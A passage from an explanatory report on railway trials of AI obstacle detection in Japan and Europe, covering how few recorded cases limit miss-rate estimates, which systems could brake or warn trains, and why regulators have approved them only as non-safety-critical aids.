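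Kintetsu has published little evidence. A review of about 80 days of recordings found seven cases in which people stayed on a crossing or could not get off at once. Even if the system detected all seven, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 35 per cent. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 would take 2,995 cases, or about 94 years of recordings at the two crossings. With fifty crossings and the same frequency of cases at each, it would take less than four years. Japan may therefore be the first country with enough cases for a useful estimate, provided that its railways also check for cases the system missed.

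### Trials that only record

Other European trials run the system in the background. On the Berlin S-Bahn, an obstacle detection system recorded without drivers or passengers noticing, according to Railmarket's *Siemens Mobility*. Railway International reports that the test was to last a year and include rain, fog, snow and dirt. Railway Pro's *SBB and Siemens Mobility trial obstacle detection system* (2025) describes a similar year-long trial that began on a Zurich S-Bahn train in August 2025, using a camera, a radar and a thermal camera.

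The AutomatedTrain project has fitted another S-Bahn train near Stuttgart with cameras, radar and LiDAR. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026), the system can run passively while a qualified driver operates the train as normal. The installation did not affect the train's existing authorisation, which shows how much easier it is to approve a component that has no influence on how the train runs.

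None of these operators appears to have published a count of missed obstacles. Even if one train ran 18 hours a day for a year without a miss, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous failures would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, some 46 times the maximum for SIL 1. The trials are more valuable for the seasons they cover. The Berlin and Zurich trials were planned to run for a full year but could not test braking. The Dutch team tested what happens when a detector brakes a train, but only on summer days.

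### What railways have approved

None of these trials ended with approval for a learned component to independently authorise a train to proceed. The table shows how much each system could do and what its operators did next.

| Trial | Power over trains | Other protection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hengelo–Enschede | Could stop or slow the train, and release it again | Safety driver, train protection | Demonstration only; the team says that it is not ready for operational use |
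| ARTE | Could take the train past a signal | Safety driver, train protection | Safety proof still to come |
| EDITA | Could stop the train | Driver on board, train protection | More tests planned for 2026 |
| Seibu | Could warn trains; AI could cancel a warning | Emergency buttons | Plans for use at crossings that need no obstacle detector |
| Kintetsu | Can warn trains | Emergency buttons | In full operation since May 2026 |
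| Berlin, Zurich, Stuttgart | None | Driver | No authorisation to drive or brake reported |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues state that the industry uses AI only where safety is not critical, but the Japanese systems are a partial exception. Nobody checks Kintetsu's alarm before it goes out, so by EPSF's definition the learned component takes part in a safety function. However, a train does not need a "clear" from the camera to proceed. If the camera misses someone, that person is in roughly the same danger as without it, unless bystanders have stopped pressing the emergency button because they trust the camera.

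Approval is much easier when a railway takes no credit for the camera in its risk analysis, because it then has no TFFR to demonstrate for it. Seibu similarly chose not to class its system as a safety device, to avoid excessive cost. The crossing network in the illustrative example could enter service now on the same terms, as an extra alarm, but the signaller would still have to check every closure.

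Seibu's trial was structured most like a test period, because it moved from recording to comparison and then to live use. But the team replaced cameras and changed the software during the trial, and did not aim to show that the system met a safety target. The Dutch and German teams wanted to find out whether automatic driving was technically possible, and they succeeded.

Depots seem the most likely place for a first European approval. Trains there carry no passengers and move slowly, so a detection range of 50 metres may be enough. Deutsche Bahn and its partners are preparing a depot pilot of remote operation with AI obstacle detection, according to Railway News' *Deutsche Bahn Spearheads AI-Powered Remote Train Operations* (2025). AŽD is more ambitious and wants daily autonomous service on a second Czech regional line by 2030.
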